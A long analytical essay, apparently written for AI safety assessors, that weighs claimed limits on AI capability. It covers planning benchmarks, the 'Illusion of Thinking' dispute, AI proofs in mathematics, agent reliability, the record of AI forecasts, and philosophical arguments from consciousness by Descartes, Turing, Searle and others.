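Kambhampati accepts that o1 was much better, but he treats it as a new kind of system, so he thinks the earlier claim about language models still holds. His view has some merit, because OpenAI had changed both the training and the amount of computation per answer. But o1 still produced its answer one piece of text at a time, and nothing in the published results suggests that it needed a separate program to check its plans. Anyone who took "LLMs can't plan" as a forecast about the next generation of chatbots would have been misled within a year.

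In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a respected planning program. GPT-5 solved fewer when the researchers disguised the names in the tasks, though the drop was smaller than for earlier models. Changing the names doesn't change the logic of a problem, so the drop is good evidence that GPT-5 still relied partly on familiar wording.

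### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple claimed in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models had a limit of their own. They gave models four kinds of puzzle and made each one steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

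The reasoning models did well on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the correct method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. The Apple team concluded that the models lacked reasoning abilities that work for problems of any size.

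Alex Lawsen replied within days with three objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author.

- The models had to write out every move, and a long enough list would not fit within the limit on their output. Some stopped early and remarked that the answer was getting too long.
- Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, nobody can get everyone across under the rules, but Apple had marked the models wrong for failing.
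- When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote one correctly.

Lawsen later explained that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes. The objection about river crossing is correct and serious. The one about output limits explains only the failures on the largest towers. At roughly ten tokens a move, a solution for 13 disks would exceed the 64,000-token limit, but the models were already failing at 10 disks, where a solution needs only about 10,000 tokens. The third objection relies on a different task, because a model can write a well-known program without being able to follow its steps accurately.

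A later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), supported each side on one puzzle. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when allowed to solve it in stages. But when the researchers used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

A sudden collapse in accuracy does not show that a model has stopped reasoning. If a model made each move correctly 99.9% of the time and a single mistake ruined the answer, it would solve 88% of towers with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and only 2% with 12, even though its skill at choosing a move stayed the same. This does not explain Apple's most interesting finding, that the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

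A scaffold can also correct a model's occasional errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave a small language model the method and asked it for one move at a time, repeating each request until one answer was far enough ahead of the others. This model was weaker than the ones Apple had tested.

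The final version of the Apple team's paper, for the NeurIPS conference in late 2025, still describes a complete collapse. That fairly describes what those models did when they had to write out the whole answer alone, but it does not establish an upper bound on what someone could get them to do.

### Research mathematics

A few people, such as Roger Penrose, said outright that AI could never do research mathematics, because they thought mathematical insight needs something no computer has. Many more thought it was decades away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from late 2023 in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. This was one of the longest estimates for any task in the survey.

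In March 2025, Petrov and colleagues published *Proof or Bluff?*, in which experts marked language models' proofs for the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The first models tested earned less than 5% of the marks, and the paper concluded that models at the time were inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning. Four months later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker.

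On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and one of the Millennium Prize problems. He found the proof with Claude and wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day. The first version had 17.4 million lines, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

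The survey's respondents had allowed for an early success, since a median forecast of 27 years leaves some chance that it would take only three. But they were badly wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. They expected a robot to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in about 17 years, a decade before they expected AI to solve a problem like this one.

Alpöge and Claude worked together, so the proof does not show that a model could have found it alone. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but has said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI's October proofs, mostly from single prompts, are better evidence about what a model can do with little help.

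### Did the tools do the work?

Marcus argues that recent progress came largely from symbolic tools, such as programs that run code or check proofs, and less from bigger language models. On this view, the critics were right about neural networks, and developers succeeded by adding the kind of software the critics had recommended. In May 2026, six months before the Riemann proof, he wrote that these methods probably work best in programming and mathematics, where results can be formally checked.

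The proof fits that description well. A checker that rejects every invalid step lets a model make many mistakes and still produce a correct proof. But a checker does not suggest which steps to try, and mathematicians had proof checkers for decades without proving the Riemann hypothesis.

Tools also cannot explain several of the other results. Without tools, models resolved Winograd's pronouns, added numbers and predicted what happens on a moving table, and the Olympiad systems of 2025 did not use a proof checker. Marcus may be right that researchers should study hybrid systems, but that does not make a model less capable if someone can connect it to a code interpreter in a few minutes.

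### Reliability

Marcus's longest-standing complaint, that the main problem with generative AI is reliability, has held up better. Current agents still make frequent mistakes in ordinary office work. The ShellBench benchmark gives agents personal tasks in a simulated world of emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. Leading agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

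The researchers ran each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored best but succeeded on all three runs for fewer than half the tasks. An agent with an independent 75% chance of success on each run would do about as badly, since 0.75³ is 42%. Some mistakes would matter a great deal to a user. In 79.5% of attempts at one task, agents failed to account for a child who needed collecting from school, and in 40.3% of attempts at another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments.

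These scores are not upper bounds. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% with one scaffold and 38.1% with another, so a better scaffold might raise the other scores too. A newer model does not necessarily help, though. In *AI #197*, Zvi judges GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical ways.

Data from real work also suggest that reliability is improving more slowly than scores on tidy tasks. Naam looked at the length of task that agents inside OpenAI complete 80% of the time. Between June and October, that length grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. Researchers who use these agents still value them highly. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months.

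### Judgement without quick feedback

Models are also weak at making choices that nobody can quickly evaluate. For example, none of the tests that models designed for METR were useful. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

OpenAI's researchers report similar problems. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents struggle to plan experiments and show good research judgement, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. Between August and October, agents succeeded at an estimated 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical tasks, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

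Those last figures do not fully fit the explanation about feedback. Software usually gives quicker feedback than an analysis does, yet the agents did worse at building infrastructure. Large software systems may be difficult for other reasons, such as the number of parts that must work together. The lack of quick feedback probably explains some of the agents' weakness in judgement, but not every gap between them and researchers.

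Writing may be another case. Mowshowitz still called AI systems remarkably bad at it the same week he reported the Riemann proof. Other readers may disagree with him, and such disagreement is also why developers find good writing hard to reward.

### Learning on the job

Most deployed language models keep the same weights from one task to the next, so an agent retains a correction for later tasks only if it or its scaffold saves the correction and retrieves it when needed. This works well for simple facts, such as a client's preferred format, but less well for skills that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words.

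Benchmarks rarely test how quickly an agent learns from one task to the next, because they start each task afresh. In real workplaces, as Lee notes, tasks are often connected, so an agent that learns slowly would fall behind an expert even if it matched the expert on each task separately.

The evidence for this limit is weaker than the evidence about reliability. Much of it comes from how developers currently deploy models, which they could change. For example, a company could fine-tune a model on its own records every night. It would have to test whether the model then improved as steadily as a good employee, without getting worse at other things.

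### Physical skill

In May 2026, Marcus expected Claude Mythos Preview to bring no meaningful improvement at physical jobs. Electricians still wire houses, and a language model cannot do this work without a robot that has good enough hands and reacts quickly to what it sees and touches. Robots also get much less practice than programming agents, which can make thousands of attempts in parallel and undo any damage.

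AI can do some physical work. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, though they use specialised driving systems rather than chatbots. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from their training data. Their control system, π0.5, started from a model trained on images and text. The robots were slow and sometimes failed, but a few years earlier most robots could handle only the rooms and objects their builders had prepared for them.

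## Do past failures show that the next claimed limit will fall too?

Electricians still wire houses, and agents still make mistakes with ordinary errands. Someone who knows what happened with chess and Go might expect these limits to fall as well. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have claimed many limits on what machines can do, and many of those limits have fallen.
2. The newly claimed limit resembles them.
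3. So the new limit will probably fall too.

Claimed limits have fallen before. But those failures are evidence against the next claimed limit only if the limits that fell are a fair sample of all the limits people have claimed and the new one resembles them in relevant ways.

### Which claims get counted?

A claim that machines will never do something is disproved once a machine does it, but only a theorem can prove it true. Suppose people had made 100 such claims without proofs and 90 were true. The record would eventually contain ten refutations, no confirmations and 90 open questions. People also remember failed predictions better than successful ones. Writers still quote the estimate that computers would need a hundred years to beat people at Go, because AlphaGo did it eight decades early, but they rarely quote those who correctly said in 1997 that electricians would still have work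 in 2026.

Famous predictions also become more extreme as people repeat them. Muehlhauser (2016) read or skimmed several histories of AI for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, and traced many predictions to their original sources. In 1960, Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying so. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

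People are also poor judges of their own records. Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to assess predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2009. The volunteers rated them true or weakly true 42% of the time. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him scores such as 102 out of 108.

### Predictions of success have failed too

Armstrong and colleagues also studied predictions of when AI would arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, had searched online for predictions made from 1950 to 2012 and found 257, of which 95 gave a timeline. Leaving out dates after 2100, the predicted dates had a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. More than a third of the predictions put AI's arrival 15 to 25 years after they were made. Predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern as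 those still open. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that such dates contain little useful information.

Muehlhauser gives a reason to be cautious about patterns in this kind of data. He examined 65 forecasts in a collection that began with the same institute's work. About 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Searchers with different contacts might have found different forecasts.

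Experts' predictions were not reliably better either. In 1955, several founders of the field proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues think this careful plan by leading experts would have seemed far more credible at the time than the criticisms of Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider. Yet Dreyfus's views proved more accurate over the next few decades.

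Dreyfus also argued by induction, since he expected the field's cycle of promises and stagnation to continue. His argument and the argument that limits keep falling can both be partly right, because predicting that something will happen by a certain date differs from claiming that it is impossible. Simon was wrong that a computer would be chess champion by 1967, but so was anyone who said it could never happen. More recently, *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis less than 11 months after the deadline.

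Safety assessors usually make claims about a limited period, for instance that a model will not gain a certain ability before the next assessment. The best evidence of how reliable such claims are comes from other short-term forecasts. Researchers can score these forecasts whether they turn out right or wrong, which avoids much of the bias in collections of famous mistakes.

### How have dated forecasts turned out?

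In August 2021 the best model scored 6.9% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of progress on MATH and three other benchmarks. The forecasters expected a MATH score of 12.7% by June 2022, but the best score by then was 50.3%, close to the 52% they had expected for 2025. They overestimated progress only on the benchmark that tested whether image classifiers could resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

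Forecasts improved after this surprise. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that his forecast for the following year was slightly too high on MATH, where the best score reached 69.6%, and somewhat too low on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of specialist knowledge. Both results were well within the range he had thought likely.

A larger test began in 2022 with a tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

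| Result that AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results all depended on how quickly language models improved, so missing them was closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen only if the results were independent. The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured only 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions scored so far, individual forecasters did not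 beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

People who expect rapid progress also make mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. But they predicted a best score of 88% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software problems, and the actual best was 80.9%.

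The forecasters did worse on two questions that matter a great deal to assessors. They expected the best model to score 62% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but it scored 82%. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to High, which it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats. They may have been right, but a model could also reach High by giving enough help to someone with basic training, and they paid too little attention to that route.

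The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) shows how quickly AI progress can catch up with a forecast. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took people about 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

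The same panel expected more general abilities to take much longer. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates may be too late, but fast progress on software tasks does not show that they are. The median expert also left a 20% chance that the panel would not recognise AGI by 2100, and so was not assuming that every limit will soon fall.

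Mathematics has produced some of the largest surprises. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds describes an earlier survey of the same panel. Experts and superforecasters each gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. That forecasting question is still formally open because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

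People have also struggled to predict when AI would match the best human forecasters. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted it would take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Cowen seems to have been right. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a July 2026 analysis found AI systems performed as well as superforecasters, and that in September an AI won a major forecasting contest for the first time.

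These forecasts underestimated AI more often than they overestimated it, sometimes by a very large margin. But an assessor who simply moved every expected date earlier would also make mistakes, because some of the dates were already too early.

### Does the new limit resemble the old ones?

Armstrong and colleagues point out that people who argue from past cases rarely justify grouping those cases together. Claims about what machines will never do range from playing Go to enjoying strawberries. The reason behind such a claim matters more than the fact that someone made it.

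Wrong guesses about AI's limits do not cast doubt on limits that have been proved. AlphaGo's victory is no evidence that a program will someday solve the halting problem. Likewise, past surprising inventions give no reason to expect a perpetual-motion machine, because conservation of energy rules out every design. But people can infer too much from a theorem. There are proofs, for example, that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance, yet Armstrong and colleagues note that a program could still outperform people in every situation a person would ever meet.

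Other claimed limits have a reason behind them but no proof. Mint's *AI helped crack a 167 year-old math hypothesis* argues that AI is unlikely to conquer economic forecasting. Publishing a theorem about prime numbers doesn't change them, but a forecast that inflation will persist may change what people buy and lend, and so change inflation. This argument is better than most because it identifies a difficulty that greater intelligence may not remove. However, it also applies to human economists, so it gives no reason to think they will stay ahead of AI. A trader can also avoid some of the problem by keeping a forecast private. Precise economic forecasts may remain impossible even if AI becomes better at forecasting than any person.

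In some past cases, a machine passed a test without convincing people that it had the ability the test was meant to measure. Two of the people who proposed the Winograd pronoun test still deny that the models that beat it had common sense. The Riemann proof has started a similar dispute. Yudkowsky thinks its methods should extend to anything people can definitely test. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and programming, so that a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

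Planning a wedding for 100 guests was one of ten tasks in a set of predictions for 2026. When Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored the predictions in August, AI systems had earned perfect marks at the year's Mathematical Olympiad, but planning the wedding was still far off. The author concedes that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. The same bias probably affects the wider record, because a claimed limit can be publicly disproved only if someone states it clearly enough to test. Past failures are therefore weaker evidence about vaguer abilities such as good judgement.

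This objection matters less when the test closely resembles the harm. If a model breaks into a well-defended network, the owners are harmed whether or not the model understands what a network is.

### What should an assessor conclude?

The record shows that when an expert cannot see how a machine could do something, this is weak evidence that a machine cannot do it. That conclusion is about a kind of argument, so it can be true even if many of the claimed limits are real, and the record does not show that every limit will fall.

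Suppose experts cannot see how a machine would do 80% of the tasks that will stay out of reach for the next five years, or 60% of the tasks that machines will learn in that time. An assessor who gives a task even odds of staying out of reach should raise that chance only to 57% on learning that experts cannot see how a machine would do it. If the 60% were 10%, the chance would rise to 89%. Nobody knows the real figures, but the forecasts above suggest that experts often fail to foresee abilities that arrive within a few years.

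Armstrong and colleagues apply similar reasoning to arguments that advanced AI could not be dangerous. Critics had often proposed easy refutations of the danger, and each time people who thought it was real had found flaws in them. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend not relying on a new refutation until other people have examined it publicly. An assessor can treat a new argument for a limit the same way, and ask who has tried to find a way around it.

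An assessor who must decide before the matter is settled should also not treat a small probability as zero. Suppose forecasters give a model a 2.3% chance of gaining a dangerous ability, the same chance the superforecasters gave AI of winning Olympiad gold. If the ability would lead to a catastrophe one time in ten without safeguards, the risk of catastrophe without them is 0.23%. This is more than twice the 0.1% ceiling that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example for a safety case, even if the forecasters have not underestimated AI again.

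The assessor also has to allow for the time it takes to build safeguards. If a safeguard takes a year to build and the developer waits until a model shows the ability, the model will lack it for a year. Developers should therefore start early on slow safeguards against severe harms, and bring the work forward if test scores rise faster than expected. They can wait when a safeguard is quick to add or the harm would be small.

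## Does a lack of consciousness limit what a system can do?

Some people who doubt that AI could become dangerous argue that a machine has no inner life, so certain things will always be beyond it. This argument doesn't rely on proofs or failed tests. Turing suspected that it was behind many of the claims he collected about what machines would never do. He noticed that people were little impressed by descriptions of how a machine could do one of these things, because they thought any mechanical method was "rather base".

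Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The system is not conscious.
2. Ability X requires consciousness.
3. So the system cannot do X.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and if both were true they would give a hard bound. No prompt, tool or amount of computation would help the system do X, unless it also made the system conscious. But the first premise alone does not show that the system can't do X. A pocket calculator is presumably not conscious, yet it does arithmetic better than any person. The argument therefore needs the second premise to connect what a system experiences with what it can do.

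If a system does X, at least one premise must be false. Hofstadter faced a similar choice over Deep Blue and gave up the premise that chess requires thought.

The first premise is also uncertain. Researchers have tried to estimate the chance that an AI system is conscious by applying many theories of consciousness to it and combining the results. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, reports that the latest such estimates range from 1% to 80%, depending on the assumptions. Someone certain of the second premise could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 99% confident that the system cannot do X.

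### Experience and access

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "consciousness". *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) describes phenomenal consciousness as the capacity for subjective experience, such as seeing a colour or feeling pain, and access consciousness as the availability of information to guide reasoning and behaviour. Someone with a stone in their shoe normally has both. They feel pain, and they can use the information that something is wrong to say where it hurts and decide to stop walking.

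The argument can seem stronger than it is because each premise is most plausible in a different sense.

| Sense of "conscious" | "The system is not conscious" | "X requires consciousness" |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal | Plausible for many systems, but nobody has an agreed test | Needs an argument that experience itself is necessary |
| Access | False of many systems, at least in part | Often plausible, since nobody can plan with information that is unavailable to them |

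If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow. Anyone making the argument has to choose one sense, and neither sense gives an assessor a new way to establish a bound.

Suppose "conscious" means having experience, beyond anything the system does with information. A system without experience could then process information in exactly the same way as a system with it, and would produce the same outputs. An assessor therefore couldn't infer anything about a system's behaviour from its lack of experience.

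Consciousness could instead mean having a certain function, such as making information available to many processes at once. A system without that function may well be unable to do some things, but an assessor would have to measure the system's capabilities to find out whether it has the function. Some of these functions are also very common. VanRullen (2025) points out in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* that something like access consciousness exists trivially in most recent AI systems, because the results of some computations feed into others.

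Researchers at Anthropic identified a part of Claude's internal processing that they compared to a "global workspace", which one theory of consciousness describes as a shared space that broadcasts information across the brain. Hoel reports that when they disabled much of this workspace, Claude kept most of its language ability but became worse at multi-step reasoning. Critics dispute whether it is a global workspace in the theory's sense. The drop in reasoning is informative either way, but the researchers found it by testing the model. The drop also doesn't establish a firm upper bound, because transformers can sometimes repair themselves after this kind of damage.

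### A machine without a soul

In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes derived limits on what a machine can do from what it lacks. He imagined machines that looked like people and copied their actions as far as possible, and proposed two tests that would always tell them apart from people.

The first test was conversation. Descartes could imagine a machine that spoke when touched, for instance by crying out that it was hurt, but he did not think a machine could arrange words in enough different ways to reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, as even the least intelligent person can.

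The second test was the range of things a machine could do. A machine might do many things as well as people or better, as a clock does in measuring time, but it would fail at others. Descartes argued that people use reason on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, so no machine could in practice contain enough arrangements to deal with everything in life.

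This is a good argument against a machine that stores a separate response for every situation, because there are too many situations. But Descartes did not consider that a mechanism could be general. One computer can run any program, and a language model can answer sentences that nobody has written before.

Chatbots now pass the first test in ordinary conversation. No machine has fully passed the second, since agents still fail at everyday errands and robots at much physical work. But the lack of a soul is a poor explanation for these failures, because a better scaffold, which nobody would say supplies part of a soul, can raise a model's score on such errands.

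Descartes attributed reasoning and language use to the rational soul, not just the capacity for experience, which made his claim testable. If a machine passes his tests, either it has a rational soul or the tasks do not require one.

### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's reply

On 9 June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, gave a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons, published as *The mind of mechanical man* (Jefferson, 1949). He said that we could not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a sonnet or composed a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". He added that no mechanism could feel, among other things, pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fuse. *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters* (Crosthwaite, 2011) quotes the passage in full.

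Jefferson's condition in this passage was about why a machine wrote a sonnet and whether it knew that it had, so a machine could write excellent poetry and still fail his test. He did not say that a machine could never write a good sonnet, and he even called it "an easy contrivance" to make a machine signal a feeling artificially.

Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would be true of other people, so each of us would have to doubt that anyone else thinks. In practice we follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

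Turing then imagined an oral examination of a machine that has written a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine an easy contrivance if it could keep giving answers like these.

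The examination is a good test of whether the machine can discuss poetry but a weaker test of whether it feels anything, because a machine without feelings might give the same answers. Jefferson could therefore have kept his view about feelings, but he could not have used it to predict which questions the machine would get wrong. Turing accepted that consciousness is mysterious but thought he could discuss what machines can do without solving the mystery first.

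*Can Machines Think?*, an early article in the journal *Philosophy* that cites Jefferson, argues that if a machine said "I feel toothache", we would not give the words the significance they have when a person says them, and might suppose that there was a gramophone record inside. That seems reasonable for toothache, but instructions for breaking into a network work equally well whether or not their author meant anything by them.

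### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument that computers lack understanding also has the least bearing on what they can do. Searle (1980) made it in *Minds, brains, and programs*, in response to work on a program that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. People say no when asked whether he ate the hamburger, although the story never mentions it. Some researchers claimed that a program literally understood the story if it gave such answers.

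Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to send out in response to those that come in, and he identifies them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are stories and questions, or that the ones he sends out are answers. Searle supposes the rules become so good that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers". He still understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

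Some critics reply that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and would still not understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about this, but an assessor does not need to settle it to judge what a system can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes Searle's later summary, in which the man passes the Turing test for understanding Chinese without understanding a word.

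Searle needs the room's answers to be perfect. If the room made mistakes that no Chinese speaker would make, his opponents could say that it lacked understanding only because its program was not good enough. He therefore assumes from the start that the room performs as well as a Chinese speaker, so nobody can use his argument to predict a difference in performance. Bender and Koller's octopus was supposed to fail when the islander asked for help with a bear, whereas Searle's room would, by assumption, answer the same request well in Chinese.

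### Zombies

David Chalmers takes the separation further with the philosophical zombie, a being that is physically identical to a person and behaves in exactly the same way but has no conscious experience. It would complain of toothache and go to the dentist without feeling any pain.

Philosophers disagree about whether zombies, beings physically identical to conscious people but without experience, are possible. Neither answer gives a bound on AI. If zombies are possible, a being can have every human ability without experience. If they are impossible, anything physically identical to a conscious person is also conscious. A computer is not physically identical to a person, so their impossibility would not show what a computer without experience could do.

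*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) takes the second view because conscious experience is one of the causes of human action, but it also says that we have no argument that intelligent action requires a conscious agent. These positions are consistent, because something other than consciousness can cause similar action in machines. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares consciousness to blood, which a human arm needs to work but a robot arm does not. Inferring that machines need consciousness because people use it is the same mistake as inferring that a chess program must think like a grandmaster.

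The comparison does not prove that every ability is like lifting an arm. Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that superintelligence does not require conscious experience. But anyone who claims a bound has to show that no other mechanism would work.

### Intelligence and consciousness as separate scales

VanRullen plots intelligence and consciousness on separate axes of a graph. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To show that the two need not rise together, he imagines a magic wand that makes an AI system conscious without changing its intelligence. Used on a system as intelligent as a mouse, the wand would make it conscious but no more capable. He suggests that people expect intelligence and consciousness to rise together because more intelligent animals seem to have richer inner lives. VanRullen concludes that, to a first approximation,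 the risk of an AI system destroying humanity depends on its intelligence, not its consciousness.

VanRullen thinks current models are probably not conscious. He assumes that experience requires grounding, which links a system's symbols to what it perceives and does, and that language models lack the right form of it. But he adds that thought, understanding and intelligence might not require grounding, even if experience does. So he accepts the argument's first premise, at least tentatively, but doesn't derive any limit on ability from it.

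Some theories support the first premise even more strongly. Under integrated information theory, as VanRullen describes it, a neural network simulated on conventional chips cannot be conscious, whatever it computes. If that is right, Claude was not conscious when it worked on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof is still correct.

VanRullen also rated the AI systems of the time as low in intelligence, which looks badly out of date after the mathematical results of late 2026. His main thesis does not depend on that rating. If anything, the results support the thesis, since models became far more capable without anyone having to show that they had become conscious.

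He quotes a similar thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose you analyse a program and find that running it will destroy the human race. Russell says that learning whether the program will also create a form of machine consciousness should not change your prediction.

Russell's example assumes that you can already work out what the program will do. Nobody can do this reliably for a large neural network, so in principle consciousness could be a clue to abilities that testers had missed. But it would not be a useful clue, because establishing whether a model feels anything is much harder than testing whether it can, for example, write a working exploit, which is itself difficult.

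### Does danger require desires?

Another version of the argument is that a system without experience has no desires, so it will never set out to harm anyone. Searle argued this in the *New York Review of Books* in 2014, in a review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes Searle's conclusion that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" and are not a real danger on their own.

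Searle accepted that behaviour is all that matters when a computer flies a plane or plays chess. He thought a malicious superintelligence was different, because its malice would have to be real, and real malice requires consciousness. He also accepted that a conscious person could program robots to kill everyone in sight. So even if he is right about motives, his argument does not rule out misuse, where a person supplies the goal.

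A lack of consciousness does not rule out accidents either, because a system can pursue a goal without feeling any desire for it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed in this sense because it prefers winning to losing. A model trained only to predict human text is not, but developers usually make it so by training it to follow instructions and rewarding answers that people like. Even without that training, anyone can put a goal in the model's prompt, and a scaffold can then act on what the model predicts a person with that goal would write. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also defines agency by observable behaviour, so a chess program need not "want" to win in any human sense.

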